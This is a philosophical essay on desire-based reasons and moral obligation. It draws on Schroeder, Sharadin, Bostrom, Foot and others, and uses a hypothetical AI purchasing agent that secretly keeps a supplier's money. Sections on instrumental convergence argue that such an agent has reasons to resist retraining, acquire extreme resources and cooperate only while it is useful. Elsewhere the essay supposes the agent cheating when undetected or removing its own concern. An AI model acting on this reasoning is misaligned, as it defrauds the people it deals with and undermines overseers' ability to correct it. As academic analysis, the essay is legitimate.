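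Schroeder says that having a reason just consists in being in Ronnie's situation, with Ronnie's psychology. He denies that his theory rests on a further principle, that everyone has a reason to satisfy their desires, because no desire could explain that principle without going in a circle. If he is right, we can describe what reasons are entirely in terms of desires, facts and their effects. Someone who worries about the gap between "is" and "ought" may object that this changes the subject, since the wish for paperclips still hasn't justified anything. Schroeder's main argument for defining reasons this way, which he repeats in his *Reply to Shafer-Landau, McPherson, and Dancy* (2010), is that two situations can't differ in what anyone has reason to do unless they also differ in some non-normative way. He thinks that something must explain this, and that the explanation is easy if reasons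 consist in non-normative facts. He calls the argument suggestive rather than conclusive.

On Schroeder's definition, as on Williams's view, the desire for gin gives the man no reason to drink the petrol, because drinking petrol doesn't promote getting gin. But the man may also want to drink what is in the bottle, and the definition then gives him a reason to drink it. Schroeder says he could easily limit the theory to informed desires. He left it unlimited in the book partly to show that it could survive without that limit.

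### When an act promotes an outcome

Schroeder's definition depends on promotion, the relation between an act and a desire when the act helps to bring about what the agent wants. Nathaniel Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, sets out the usual account in terms of probability. If G is the agent's goal, an act promotes G if and only if

pr(G | the agent does the act) > B

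where the left side is the probability of achieving G if the agent does the act, and B is a baseline. Opening an umbrella in the rain promotes your goal of staying dry because you are more likely to stay dry than if you do nothing. It doesn't promote your goal if the umbrella is full of holes or you are already under a canopy. But it is surprisingly difficult to say what B should be in general.

Suppose B is the probability of achieving the goal if the agent does nothing. Artie has applied for a job at Princeton. He will get it if he does nothing and lose it if he does anything at all, such as asking about his application. Doing nothing obviously promotes his goal. But this baseline implies that it doesn't, because the probability that he gets the job if he does nothing can't be greater than itself.

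Suppose instead that B is the probability that the agent achieves the goal if he doesn't do the act. Artie can now email the chair of the department, the dean or the president. He will get the job if he writes to the chair or the dean, but not if he writes to the president. If he doesn't write to the chair, he will write to the dean, so his chance of getting the job is the same either way. This baseline therefore implies that writing to the chair doesn't promote his goal, even though it guarantees that he gets the job.

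A third suggestion is that B is the probability just before the agent acts. Artie has got the job and wants tenure. He can publish regularly, sporadically or never, and Sharadin gives these probabilities:

| Plan | Chance that Artie adopts it | Chance of tenure if he does |
|---|---|---|
| Publish regularly | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Publish sporadically | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| Never publish | 0.02 | 0.001 |

Before Artie chooses, his chance of tenure is (0.88 × 0.95) + (0.10 × 0.75) + (0.02 × 0.001), or about 0.911. If he publishes sporadically, it falls to 0.75. So this baseline implies that publishing sporadically works against his getting tenure, which Sharadin finds absurd.

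One could reply that publishing sporadically really would make Artie less likely to get tenure, since he was probably going to publish regularly. But consider a lazier colleague with the same options, whose chances are 0.10 of publishing regularly, 0.10 of publishing sporadically and 0.80 of never publishing. Her chance of tenure beforehand is about 0.17, and publishing sporadically would raise it, so doing so promotes her goal. It would be strange if she had a reason to publish sporadically that Artie lacked, just because she was less likely to work hard.

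Sharadin's solution, which he developed with Finnur Dellsén, is to stop asking whether an act promotes a goal by itself. We should compare it with a particular alternative. Doing one act *rather than* another promotes G if and only if

pr(G | the agent does the first act) > pr(G | the agent does the second act).

Whether an act promotes a goal depends on the alternative it is compared with. Publishing sporadically promotes Artie's goal compared with never publishing, but not compared with publishing regularly. Similarly, writing to the chair promotes getting the job if the alternative is writing to the president, but makes no difference if the alternative is writing to the dean. When we say that an act promotes a goal without naming the alternative, the conversation usually makes clear which one we mean.

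If promotion is contrastive in this way, so are the reasons that depend on it. Suppose the paperclip version has an order of paperclips to fill. If it withholds the supplier's money, it can buy spare wire, and its chance of filling the order is, say, 0.97. If it pays, its chance is 0.90. If it cancels the deal and sends the parts back, its chance is only 0.10. Paying raises its chance by 0.80 compared with cancelling, so it has a reason to pay rather than cancel. But paying lowers its chance by 0.07 compared with withholding, so it has a reason to withhold rather than pay. The supplier could truthfully tell the agent that paying would help it fill its order, but that wouldn't show that the agent should pay rather than keep the money.

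The agent's chance after withholding payment is 0.97 if nobody finds out, but it might be 0.60 if the supplier would notice and refuse further deliveries. The agent would then have a reason to pay rather than withhold, even with the same desires, though this reason fails the power test.

An order is either filled or not, but the goal of making as many paperclips as possible can be met to different degrees. Some philosophers explain promotion in terms of how well the world fits the goal. If Sia wants to count every grain of sand on a beach, a world where she has counted 99% of them fits her goal better than one where she has counted half. An act promotes her goal if the world in which she does it fits the goal better than the world did before. On this account, an agent can also promote a goal that it can't possibly achieve. Sharadin and Dellsén combine fit with probability by comparing how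 well the world can be expected to fit the goal after each act.

### Reasons that almost any desire would support

If the paperclip version's reasons depend on its desires, it seems we can't count on it having a reason to treat the supplier well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a conflict between three claims. The first is that some acts are wrong for any agent, whatever it wants. The second is that if an act is wrong for an agent, the agent has a reason not to do it. The third is that an agent has a reason to do something only if doing it would serve one of its desires. If all three are true and paying would serve none of the agent's desires, withholding the money both is and isn't wrong.

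Philosophers have given up different claims to escape this. Schroeder mentions J. L. Mackie, who concluded that nothing is really wrong, and Gilbert Harman, who held that wrongness is relative to those who have the relevant reasons. Philippa Foot denied that wrongness always comes with a reason. Schroeder tries to keep all three claims. He thinks some acts might promote something each agent wants, even if agents want very different things. Sharadin imagines a magic button that immediately achieves one of the goals of whoever presses it. Every agent with a goal would have a reason to press it.

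Real acts don't work like that, so Schroeder has to find a more realistic connection. According to McPherson, Schroeder suggests that everyone has a reason to help a woman called Katie, whatever their interests, because she needs help. He also argues that Mary, who wants new shoes, has a reason to get her beliefs right on any subject. Her beliefs depend on one another, so a mistake about something seemingly unrelated might eventually keep her from getting the shoes. The same is true of other desires, so everyone would have a reason to believe what is true.

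Schroeder wants a reason that survives the loss of any one desire because other desires would support it too. It would be simpler to base the reason on one desire that every agent must have, but the reason would then disappear if an agent could somehow lose that desire. The desire test requires much the same robustness. If Schroeder's strategy worked for promises, the purchasing agent would have a reason to pay whether it wanted profit, paperclips or something else.

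To get this result, Schroeder sets a very low bar for what counts as promoting a desire. If you want to get home on time, he suggests, you have a reason to do anything that has some chance of getting you there on time. McPherson objects that almost anything has some chance of doing that, including scratching your ear or running in the opposite direction. The argument about true beliefs also works for false ones. Suppose your keys are in the kitchen but you wrongly think Amy has them. You would find them sooner if you also wrongly thought Amy was in the kitchen. If every remote chance counts, Katie's need for help may give everyone both a reason to help her and a reason to harm her, a result McPherson calls "explosion".

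He adds that loosening what counts as promoting a desire is unlikely to recover morality. Promotion is the same relation whatever the act or desire, but moral reasons favour particular acts, such as helping people and keeping promises. Schroeder's theory doesn't seem to explain why the relation would hold for these acts and not for harmful ones.

Contrastive promotion would stop reasons from multiplying, but it would also make it harder for Schroeder to show that every agent has a reason to help Katie. Scratching your ear rather than walking to the station doesn't make you more likely to get home on time, so wanting to get home on time gives you no reason to do it. But helping Katie rather than walking past her would also have to raise the chance of something that each agent wants, and for many agents it probably doesn't. For example, a paperclip maker that meets Katie on its way to a wire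 shop has a reason to keep walking.

In his *Reply*, Schroeder says that McPherson misdescribes his view of promotion, though he admits that the book suggests McPherson's reading. He also gives up the idea that nearly any desire can support moral reasons, and now thinks it is enough if every moral agent has some desire that can. Children and some clever animals seem to act for reasons without being able to appreciate moral ones, so moral reasons may not apply to everything that has reasons. The revised view is more plausible, but it loses much of what made the theory promising for artificial agents. The paperclip version might have desires, plans and reasons without being one of the agents who share moral reasons.

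### Instrumental convergence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, also argues that agents with very different goals have reasons in common, but his conclusion is much less reassuring. He claims that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal (the orthogonality thesis). He adds that some things make an agent more likely to achieve its goals across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them (the instrumental convergence thesis).

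In Bostrom's examples, an agent with a goal for next year has a reason to still exist next year. It also has a reason to keep its goal, because it is more likely to achieve a goal it still has. Better reasoning, better technology, matter and energy help with most projects. If he is right, an AI whose goal is to make paperclips has a reason to resist retraining, because a retrained agent would make fewer paperclips.

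Resource acquisition is the most worrying example. Bostrom argues that even an agent with modest aims could use spare resources to make backups, build defences or work out better ways to use what it already has. He also thinks that advanced technology would make it very easy to acquire more. An agent that could build a self-replicating spacecraft would need to launch only one to start settling much of the universe. Expansion could then be worthwhile even if the extra resources were of little use.

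Bostrom uses this to warn about agents that behave well only because doing so serves their goals. We might arrange things so that a superintelligence (an agent far more intelligent than any human) best achieves its goal by promoting human welfare or acting morally. But if it wants to calculate digits of pi and comes to expect more digits from destroying humanity than from cooperating, it will stop cooperating at once. The paperclip version is a small-scale example. If the AI has paid its supplier only to keep the deliveries coming, we can't infer from its record what it will do once it no longer needs the supplier.

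Schroeder and Bostrom each find an act that seems to promote almost any goal and conclude that almost any agent has a reason to do it. Sharadin points out that Kant and John Rawls argued similarly. On a common interpretation, Kant held that we all have a reason to want to live in a world where people are disposed to help each other, because we will all sometimes need help. Rawls thought that people with different ideas of a good life would all want certain goods, and he used this in his argument for principles of justice. Such arguments usually lead to something we already approve of, Sharadin notes, but Bostrom's leads to catastrophe.

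The conclusions differ because what is useful to an agent depends on its situation as well as its goals. Kant's argument is about people who can't get everything they need by themselves. Bostrom is thinking mainly of an agent with no serious rivals, which could take what it needs. He accepts that an agent without easy ways to acquire resources, or with competitors of similar power, might not find expansion worthwhile. A purchasing agent in an ordinary company is closer to the people in Kant's argument, since it needs suppliers, banks and a working power supply. If it became powerful enough to manage without them, it would move towards Bostrom's case, even if its final goal stayed the same.

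Schroeder and Bostrom could also both be right. The same agent might have a reason to help Katie and a reason to take her money. To know what the agent should do, or what it will do, we need to know which reason is stronger.

Bostrom mentions one way usefulness could lead to something more reliable. An agent that potential partners can't trust to keep its side of a bargain will miss out on good deals. It might therefore give itself a new final goal of honouring its commitments, and let others check that it has done so. The paperclip version could have a good reason to do this before approaching a supplier. It would then want to pay even when it could safely cheat. But it has this reason to adopt the goal only if the supplier can check. An agent that has already received its parts without changing its goals has no reason of this kind to start wanting to pay for them.

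### Whether promotion supports Bostrom's conclusion

Sharadin thinks Bostrom's argument fails once we are careful about promotion. He states it like this:

1. A superintelligent agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of its goals.
2. Almost whatever the agent's goals, acting to acquire extreme levels of resources promotes them.
3. So, almost whatever its goals, it has an instrumental reason to act to acquire extreme levels of resources.

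Sharadin accepts the first premise. The second is incomplete if promotion is contrastive, because it leaves out what the agent would do instead. He illustrates this with an argument about a man called Brett. Almost whatever Brett wants, he is more likely to get it if he cooks and eats people than if he eats poison. So Brett has a reason to eat people rather than poison. We can't infer anything from this alarming-sounding conclusion about what Brett will do if he can also have soup.

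An agent probably has a reason to acquire extreme levels of resources rather than none, but here too we should worry only if it is likely to face a choice between those two options. Sharadin suggests that we could prevent such choices by guaranteeing every agent a basic income.

Sharadin denies that almost every agent has a reason to acquire extreme rather than moderate levels of resources. It would be much more dangerous if they did. If he wants to buy a stick of gum right now at the corner store, a million dollars makes him no more likely to succeed than one dollar does. If he wants to be middle class, a vast fortune would prevent it. So whether an agent has a reason to acquire more than moderate resources depends on what it wants, whereas Bostrom's argument was supposed to work for almost any desires.

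Sharadin thinks the fit account gives Bostrom no more help. A world in which you have a million and one dollars doesn't match your goal of buying gum any better than a world in which you have a million. Having enormous resources doesn't by itself make the world more like a goal, unless the goal is about having them.

This part of his argument is less convincing. If we look only at whether an act immediately makes the world more like the goal, buying flour doesn't promote your goal of baking a cake. An account of instrumental reasons is poor if it implies you have no reason to buy flour. If we include what happens later, buying flour does promote the goal, but getting extra resources might too, since Sia could use them to count more sand. Sharadin anticipates something like this, and says that if we add the chance of later success, we are back with the probability account and have to make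 it contrastive. So he needs the contrastive argument to work.

Bostrom replies that even an agent with a modest goal could use extra resources. Suppose an agent wants to make exactly 32 paperclips and has made them. It could still be wrong about the number, so it could use the resources to count them again and again. Each check would help less than the one before, but Bostrom says an agent that maximises expected utility would keep checking if it had nothing better to do and checking had no downside. Sharadin's gum example avoids this problem partly because he wants the gum right now, which leaves no time to use the million dollars. Many tasks people give to artificial agents have no such deadline.

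Sharadin answers a similar objection about open-ended goals, such as calculating the digits of pi, where more resources always seem to help. He distinguishes having resources from trying to get them. He would gladly have many millions of dollars, but he would rather not pursue them. Trying to acquire extreme levels of resources is harder than trying to acquire moderate levels and may fail in worse ways, so it might reduce the chance of achieving the goal.

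This seems right about the purchasing agent. If it tried to buy all the steel wire in the world, it would probably run out of money or have its account closed. But Bostrom has in mind an agent that can expect to get more resources without giving up much, and for that agent the difference between having resources and pursuing them matters less. Sharadin would then need to point to goals that extra resources wouldn't serve at all. There are certainly some, like wanting to be middle class, but Bostrom's stated thesis is only about a wide range of goals, so it allows for exceptions.

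Sharadin replies that we would then need to know how many of superintelligent agents' likely goals are open-ended, and he thinks nobody has shown that most possible goals are. This is a fair criticism of an argument meant to work without any knowledge of an agent's goals. But it is less reassuring about the agents companies would actually build, since companies don't choose goals at random. A company might well ask an agent to increase its profits without saying how much profit would be enough.

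Even if Sharadin is completely right, Bostrom's warning about cooperation still holds, since it doesn't require almost every goal to favour taking everything. The paperclip version has a reason to withhold rather than pay because withholding raises its chance of filling one order from 0.90 to 0.97.

### How much a reason weighs

So far we have mostly asked whether an agent has a reason, not how strong it is, and this distinction is very important to Schroeder. Even if everyone has a reason to help Katie because helping her slightly raises the chance of something they want, that reason might be far too weak to matter. A one-in-a-million chance that helping her will lead to new shoes doesn't seem to outweigh a dislike of getting wet.

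Weak reasons are less of a problem for Bostrom. His 32-paperclip agent has only a tiny reason to check its work again, but it acts on that reason because it has no stronger reason to do anything else. Sharadin suspects that reasons to do dangerous things would usually be very weak, and an agent with stronger reasons to do something else would ignore them. Unlike the paperclip agent's reason, a reason to help someone almost always competes with others, since helping takes time or money that the agent could use for its own goals.

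Schroeder replies by rejecting Proportionalism, his name for the view that the weight of a reason depends on how strong the desire is and how well the act promotes it. Without Proportionalism, a reason might be weighty even if the desire is faint or the act promotes it only slightly. He can also accept that his theory produces many surprising reasons, because most of them would weigh almost nothing.

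He then needs another account of weight. In his *Reply*, he says the weight of a reason is the weight it is correct to give it when deliberating. What is correct depends only on the right kind of reasons for and against giving it that weight. Suppose someone offers you money to ignore Katie when you decide what to do. You then have a reason to give her need no weight, but it is the wrong kind because it comes from the bribe. The right kind of reasons come from the activity itself, here deliberation, and anyone who deliberates must share them.

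This idea is promising for anyone who wants robust obligations, because the weight of the supplier's loss would not depend on how much a particular agent cared about it. Version one, which wants profit, might have only a weak desire that paying would serve. But if every deliberator had reason to give the supplier's loss great weight, version one would have a strong reason to pay.

Schroeder's account explains the weight of some reasons in terms of other reasons, which have weights of their own. This regress ends only if there is something that all deliberators have a reason to do and no reason of the right kind not to do. If it takes so little to promote a desire that everyone has a reason to do everything, nothing meets this condition, and no reason is weightier than any other. If it takes more, deliberators may not share enough reasons for the account to get started. Schroeder accepts that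 this is the fundamental tension in his theory and says he doesn't know whether he can resolve it.

Artificial agents make the problem worse. If the paperclip version counts as a deliberator, the shared reasons are only those it has too, and there may be very few. If we leave it out, we can keep more shared reasons, but we then have to explain why reasons shared by others should settle how much weight it ought to give the supplier's loss. Schroeder says that if moral reasons apply only to a smaller group, his theory will need a more realistic account of who counts as a deliberator, but he doesn't provide one.

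### The wrong explanation

Even if a philosopher showed that helping Katie would promote almost any desire, and that the resulting reason was weighty, it would still be odd to say that you should help her because it might get you new shoes. Ronnie's liking for dancing seems to be the right sort of thing to explain why he should go to a party with dancing, but it is much harder to believe that Katie's need matters because meeting it serves your desire for shoes.

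Schroeder can answer part of this. On his view, your reason to help Katie is that she needs help, and your desire for shoes is only a background condition. You can help her without thinking about shoes, so a person with desire-based reasons needn't be self-absorbed. But the explanation of why Katie's need is a reason for you still includes your desire for shoes, which is what seemed wrong in the first place.

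Schroeder shares some of this unease. He doubts that any one story about desires could fully explain our most important moral reasons, and he hopes that several overlapping stories together will. He tentatively suggests one that gives other people a larger part. When an act is morally required, others also have reasons to expect it of us and to blame us if we don't do it. An agent would then have a reason to do what is required if it wanted something it could get by meeting others' legitimate expectations, such as love, esteem, approval, or just not being despised.

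This better explains why the purchasing agent should pay. The supplier expects to be paid, and an agent that cared about such expectations would have a reason to pay that concerned the supplier itself. But the paperclip version doesn't care about them, and Schroeder suggests that such a social desire may be part of what makes something a moral agent. If so, there may be no moral complaint to make when the paperclip version doesn't pay, which the supplier would probably find unsatisfactory.

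An agent's reason to pay also depends on which social desire it has. If it wants esteem, it can keep both the money and the supplier's good opinion as long as no one discovers the missing payment. An agent that wants to meet the supplier's legitimate expectations has to pay to satisfy that desire, because the supplier expects to be paid and not just to believe that it has been. This second agent's reason to pay passes the power test, but the reason would disappear if the agent's developers trained the desire away.

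## What turns a reason into an obligation

Version three of the purchasing agent has a reason to pay the supplier if a missed payment would cause harm. But a reason is weaker than an obligation, so we still need to know whether the agent has to pay.

Philosophers usually think an obligation differs from an ordinary reason in three ways. It binds you regardless of what you want. It outweighs most of your other reasons, or excludes some of them. For example, once you have promised to pay someone, you should stop comparing payment with other uses of the money. Finally, others may blame you if you break it without an excuse. A Humean, who thinks every reason comes from something the agent wants, can explain how an agent that cares a great deal about its suppliers might have a weighty reason to pay them. It is harder for a Humean to explain how a reason could bind an agent regardless of what it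 wants.

### Rules that apply to people who don't care

Suppose you tell a traveller that he should take the four o'clock train because you think he is going home. If he is going somewhere else, you have to take back your advice. But if you tell him that he shouldn't steal, you needn't take it back when he says that he wants to steal and can get away with it. This difference can make it seem that moral rules have an authority over us that doesn't depend on our desires.

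In *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972), Foot points out that we use "should" in the same way for rules that nobody credits with such authority. A rule of etiquette is that you should answer a third-person invitation in the third person, and it applies even to people who think it is nonsense. A club secretary might tell a member that he shouldn't bring ladies into the smoking room. The secretary won't take this back on learning that the member is resigning tomorrow and doesn't care what the club thinks of him. But the member might rightly deny that he has any reason to obey, so a rule can apply to someone without giving him a reason to follow it.

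Foot thinks moral rules are no different. People act irrationally when they defeat their own purposes, and an immoral person needn't do that. Someone who sees no reason to obey moral rules "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency". A year earlier, her paper *In Defence of the Hypothetical Imperative* (1971) gave her opponents a dilemma. Either anyone can create reasons by making up silly rules and stating them with "should", or a "should" of this kind doesn't always give people a reason to act. In the second case, her opponents have to explain why the moral "should" always does.

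Foot can't find a suitable meaning for the claim that we simply *have to* do what is right. A man has to go along if strong men are pulling him, and someone with a bad cold has to stay in bed or suffer for it. A nurse has to make her rounds because she has accepted a role, which she could give up. Moral duties are meant to hold without force, penalties or prior acceptance. Foot suggests that strict teaching leaves us feeling that we can't escape morality, and that we mistake this feeling for a thought about what morality is like. A person can similarly feel as if they are falling without believing that they are moving. If she is right, training a purchasing agent to call its promises inescapable would not show that they are.

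Moral rules protect things that matter far more than correct invitations, so the people they protect have a strong reason to want everyone to follow them. But the supplier's reason to want the money does not by itself give the paperclip version a reason to hand it over.

### Volunteers

Foot rejects Kant's view that anyone who acted only on hypothetical imperatives would be pursuing their own happiness. A man may simply want other people to be well, and his charity then doesn't depend on whether helping them benefits him. He may be honest because he wants to live openly and in good faith with his neighbours, which gives him a reason not to cheat them even when he could hide it. Obligations that rest on such desires could pass the power test.

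A person's reasons to be moral would still depend on his having certain desires. Foot accepts this and compares moral people to volunteers. She says the citizens of Leningrad were not troubled during the siege by the thought that only their shared loyalty to the city kept the Germans out. Perhaps we needn't be troubled that morality depends on people caring about it. This is less reassuring about artificial agents, because the people of Leningrad had good evidence of one another's loyalty, while a supplier may not know what an AI purchasing agent cares about or whether its developers will change that next month.

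Foot also made one exception to her claim that reasons depend on desires. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) explains, she still thought in 1972 that everyone has reason to do what is in their own interest, whether they want to or not. It is unclear how this applies to the paperclip version. If it has no interests apart from its goal, the exception makes no difference. If it has others, they might still give it reason to keep the money.

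### Reasons that come from human needs

Foot later decided she had been wrong about reasons. In *The Grammar of Goodness*, she told Voorhoeve (2009) that Warren Quinn had changed her mind by asking why practical rationality would matter so much if it sometimes allowed us to act despicably. Philosophers had usually started with a theory of rationality, such as getting as much of what one wants as possible, and then tried to show that moral conduct satisfied it. Foot came to think that a theory of rationality must instead fit what we know about good conduct. On this view, a calculating man who cares nothing for morality overlooks a reason he really has.

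Foot supports this with the case of a young smoker who doesn't care whether he gets lung cancer in twenty years. Most of us think he is being silly, even though his present desires don't favour giving up. If he can have a reason to protect his future health without caring about it now, Foot sees no basis for denying that the calculating man can have a reason to be just without caring about justice. Voorhoeve suggests that the cases differ because the smoker will probably care about his health when he is older, while the calculating man may never care about anyone else. A Humean could therefore accept that future desires give us reasons now and still deny that the calculating man has a reason to be just.

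Even if Foot's later view is right about humans, it may not help with the purchasing agent. She judges living things by what their kind needs. Owls need good night vision, so an owl that sees badly at night is defective. Humans need to be able to rely on one another's promises, so a human who doesn't see a promise as a reason is defective too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this makes standards of practical rationality relative to a species. A purchasing agent isn't a living thing and has no species. We could judge it by its builder's purpose instead, but if the builder wanted paperclips, the paperclip version would meet that standard.

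### Whether morality can do without authority

Others agree with the Foot of 1972 that no rule gives everyone a reason whatever they want, but conclude that there are no moral obligations at all. Ventham (2023), in *Morality without Categoricity*, discusses Richard Joyce's version of this argument. Joyce imagines a gladiator, Celadus, who wants to throw sand in his opponent's eyes. A spectator who loves the games will insist that he ought not to, and won't change her mind when she hears that it would get him what he wants. Joyce calls this a weak categorical imperative. A strong one would also give Celadus a reason to obey, which Joyce calls "practical oomph". His argument goes roughly like this:

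1. If an agent has a moral obligation to do something, it has a reason to do it whatever it wants.
2. No agent has a reason to do anything whatever it wants.
3. So, no agent has a moral obligation to do anything.

Joyce is an error theorist, which means he thinks ordinary moral claims are mistaken because they assume something that doesn't exist. If he is right, none of the three versions has a moral obligation to pay, even though version three may have an excellent reason to pay and may always do so.

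A Humean could reject the second premise if some reason would be supported by any desires an agent might have, as Schroeder once hoped. Foot rejects the first in her 1972 paper. Joyce thinks that inescapable authority is a "non-negotiable" part of what we mean by morality, but it is hard to tell whether a belief people hold about something is part of its meaning. People concluded that there were no witches when they stopped believing that anyone had magical powers, but they went on talking about sunrise after they learned that the Earth goes round the Sun. Joyce has to show that inescapable authority is essential to the concept of morality, as magical powers were to the concept of a witch.

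Some of this disagreement is about words. Joyce and the Foot of 1972 could agree on every fact about the paperclip version, including that it has no reason to pay and that the supplier will be worse off, and still disagree about whether to call its conduct morally wrong. But Joyce has a point about what people use moral language for. If the supplier tells the agent that it ought to pay, and means that it therefore has a reason to, then on a Humean view the supplier is mistaken.

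### Obligations for those with moral desires

Ventham thinks we can keep both desire-based reasons and objective moral standards. On her view, you ought to do something, in the sense that matters for reasons, only if it might bring about something you desire. You have moral obligations only if you have moral desires, such as a desire to feed the hungry. You can have such desires without knowing which moral theory is correct.

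In Ventham's example, Bren wants to help others, and the best way to do that today is to go to a protest. But it is raining, and her cat is asleep on her lap. Bren can't stop wanting to help just because it has become inconvenient, so she still ought to go. Ventham takes this to show that an obligation can depend on a desire and still be inescapable.

This describes Bren's situation well, but it weakens the meaning of "inescapable". Bren can't get rid of her desire at will, yet she would have no obligation if she had never had it. The difference may seldom matter for humans, whose moral desires tend to last, but it matters much more for a purchasing agent whose developers can remove its concern for suppliers. The agent might even be able to remove that concern on its own before a large payment was due, though it would have a reason not to as long as it still cared.

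Ventham adds that what is right doesn't vary with what people want. She compares morality to the law of a country, which exists independently of any citizen's desires but doesn't apply to babies, animals or people who live elsewhere. In the same way, she says, moral principles are objective, and our desires affect only whether they apply to us.

A country's law applies to a thief who has no desire to obey it. Babies are exempt because they can't understand the law, and foreigners because they live elsewhere, so neither exemption depends on what anyone wants. The comparison with law fits Foot's 1972 view better, since the thief is subject to a rule that may give him no reason to obey.

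Ventham also argues that her view correctly identifies who has moral obligations. Rocks have no desires, most animals have no moral desires, and children seem to become responsible as they start to care about telling the truth for its own sake. However, children also learn to understand promises and control themselves at about the same time. She accepts in a note that moral desires and moral obligations might appear together because of something else, such as an ability to recognise moral reasons. The paperclip version separates these possibilities because it understands contracts and can plan ahead but has no moral desires. Its nearest human equivalent is an adult who has never had any moral desires. Ventham readily says that such a person has no moral obligations, but anyone who doubts that will also doubt that the agent has none.

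Her view also doesn't guarantee that obligations take priority, because an agent's moral desire may be weaker than its other desires. Ventham replies that a reason's weight may not depend on how strong the desire is, or that lasting desires may be stronger than they feel. If neither reply works, she would accept that we sometimes have most reason not to do what is morally best. The first reply needs a separate account of weight, which Schroeder had trouble providing. So version three might have a moral obligation to pay and still have more reason to spend the money on something else it wants.

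### Obligations from social practices

In *Everywhere Chimerical*, Dannenberg (2021) starts with social practices such as property and promising, whose rules define roles and what people in those roles must do. A decent person keeps her word because she has a deep regard for the practice of promising and takes pride in being someone others can trust. She needn't believe that reason commands her to do so.

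This view comes from Hume, who told a story about people who could all gain by cooperating but couldn't trust one another. Promises let one person act first and rely on the other to do their part later, as the supplier did by delivering the parts. People at first follow the rules out of self-interest, but over time come to respect them for their own sake. Dannenberg thinks such a story helps people who already care about promising understand what it is for. It doesn't prove to someone who has never cared that they must keep their promises. That person may need a different reason, such as a penalty.

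Christine Korsgaard objects that this regard may not survive reflection. She imagines a lawyer who finds a will that nobody else knows about. It leaves a dead man's fortune to his wasteful nephew, while an earlier will left it to medical research. If the lawyer accepts Hume's theory, she knows that she disapproves of destroying wills because doing so usually has bad effects. But destroying this one would have good effects, so her disapproval may seem to her a mere habit that she would be better off without.

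Dannenberg replies with a distinction from John Rawls. Some rules only summarise what usually works best, and it makes sense to drop them when something else would work better. Other rules belong to a practice, such as promising, which would be useless if people kept their promises only when this seemed best, because nobody could rely on them. Those who value the practice therefore have to let its rules settle most decisions. This is a better explanation of how an obligation can exclude other reasons than one that only compares the strengths of desires.

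The exclusion isn't absolute, though. Dannenberg treats an obligation as something to take into account in deciding what to do, and thinks the lawyer knows she has one but may still wonder whether to break it. Dannenberg would probably reveal the will, but doubts that this could be justified to the families of people who died for lack of the research. In her later work, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Foot also thought it could be reasonable to break a trivial promise for an unexpected chance to do something one had long wanted to do.

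None of the three purchasing agents values promise-keeping for its own sake. Version three comes closest, but it cares about avoiding harm. If the supplier is so rich that it wouldn't miss the money, or if another supplier needs the money more, version three may see no reason to keep its promise. It treats promise-keeping as a rule of thumb for avoiding harm, so Korsgaard's problem applies to it in full.

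Whether the agents have an obligation depends on which part of Dannenberg's account creates it. If the rules create it, all three must pay, provided that an artificial agent can make a promise and wasn't just passing on its company's. If regard for the rules is also necessary, none has to pay. Dannenberg seems to accept, in discussing marriage vows, that a practice binds people if and only if they sincerely take themselves to be bound. But we would normally say that a swindler who has never cared about promises still breaks one when he disappears with the money. It seems better to say that the rules apply to everyone who takes part, and that regard for them explains why some participants also have a reason to comply.

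### What we can say to the paperclip version

Suppose the paperclip version keeps the money and nobody can make it pay. It has still acted wrongly by our standards. Foot notes that words like "dishonest" and "unjust" don't stop applying to someone because he is indifferent to morality, and may apply partly because he is. A man can't opt out of moral assessment the way he can avoid being a bad husband by not marrying. The paperclip version made a promise, took the parts and secretly kept the money, so we can call it dishonest regardless of what it wants.

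We may also resist the agent. Foot says that when someone has no moral concerns, we can still take measures to stop them from doing harm. The supplier could demand payment in advance, and the operator could take control of the account. We need to justify these measures by our own reasons, not the agent's. A farmer can fence out foxes without thinking they have a reason to stay away. Our own moral standards may still limit what we do. For example, hurting the agent over an unpaid invoice might be wrong if it could suffer.

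But it doesn't follow that the agent has a reason to pay. In the earlier example, it was more likely to fill its order by withholding the money undetected than by paying. On a Humean view, it therefore had no reason to pay rather than withhold, and telling it that it ought to pay would be bad advice.

Foot suggests that we could stop using "should" for people who don't share our moral aims. Members of a campaign might agree that they should get a shopkeeper to move his premises, without saying that *he* should move. In the same way, we could say that we should get the agent to pay. Foot thinks we would lose only one way of expressing hostility to outsiders, but we would also lose a way of saying that the supplier has a claim on this particular agent because of its promise. The supplier would have no such claim on someone who had promised nothing, even if that person were equally able to provide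 the money.

We can keep that claim if an obligation needs only a rule that applies to the agent and a legitimate demand by someone else. The paperclip version then has to pay regardless of what it wants or how powerful it is, and retraining doesn't cancel the debt. This obligation passes all three tests, but the agent may have no reason to fulfil it. If an obligation must also give the agent a reason, a Humean has to say that the paperclip version has no obligation to pay, and that version three could lose its obligation through retraining.

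### Blame without a desire to address

Blaming an agent for something it had no reason not to do may seem odd. Ventham quotes Benjamin Kiesewetter, who thinks that criticising someone partly means judging that they had decisive reason to act differently. If he is right, a Humean can't coherently criticise the paperclip version for keeping the money.

Ventham first answers that most people have moral desires, so we can usually criticise them for failing to act on what they care about. This doesn't address the paperclip version. She also says that we can criticise people for what they want. If Marlene would rather reorganise her bookshelf than help prevent an injustice, we can call her selfish, even if she most wants to stay at home. We can also criticise things that have no reasons, such as a noisy bird or a storm that damages trees.

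The last examples show that criticism doesn't always require reasons, but blame still might. Nobody thinks the storm has broken an obligation or should make amends. Calling Marlene selfish is more like blame, partly because we assume she could come to care about other people. We may have no grounds to assume that the paperclip version could do so without being retrained.

Blame could also be useful without appealing to a moral desire. Ventham imagines someone who drops litter and doesn't care about clean streets. If you complain, he may pick it up to avoid looking bad, and he might eventually start to care. The paperclip version might likewise pay if a complaint threatened its deliveries. But the complaint would work only as a threat, and nobody could make it without knowing about the missing payment.

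Ventham thinks that when we tell very young children that they ought to be truthful, we are mainly training them to care about the truth. Similarly, if developers penalised an AI purchasing agent for keeping money it owed, it might come to want to pay. That possibility would give the developers a good reason to respond to its failures before it had any desire they could appeal to. But it wouldn't show that the agent deserved blame for those failures, just as teaching a child doesn't show that the child was already responsible.

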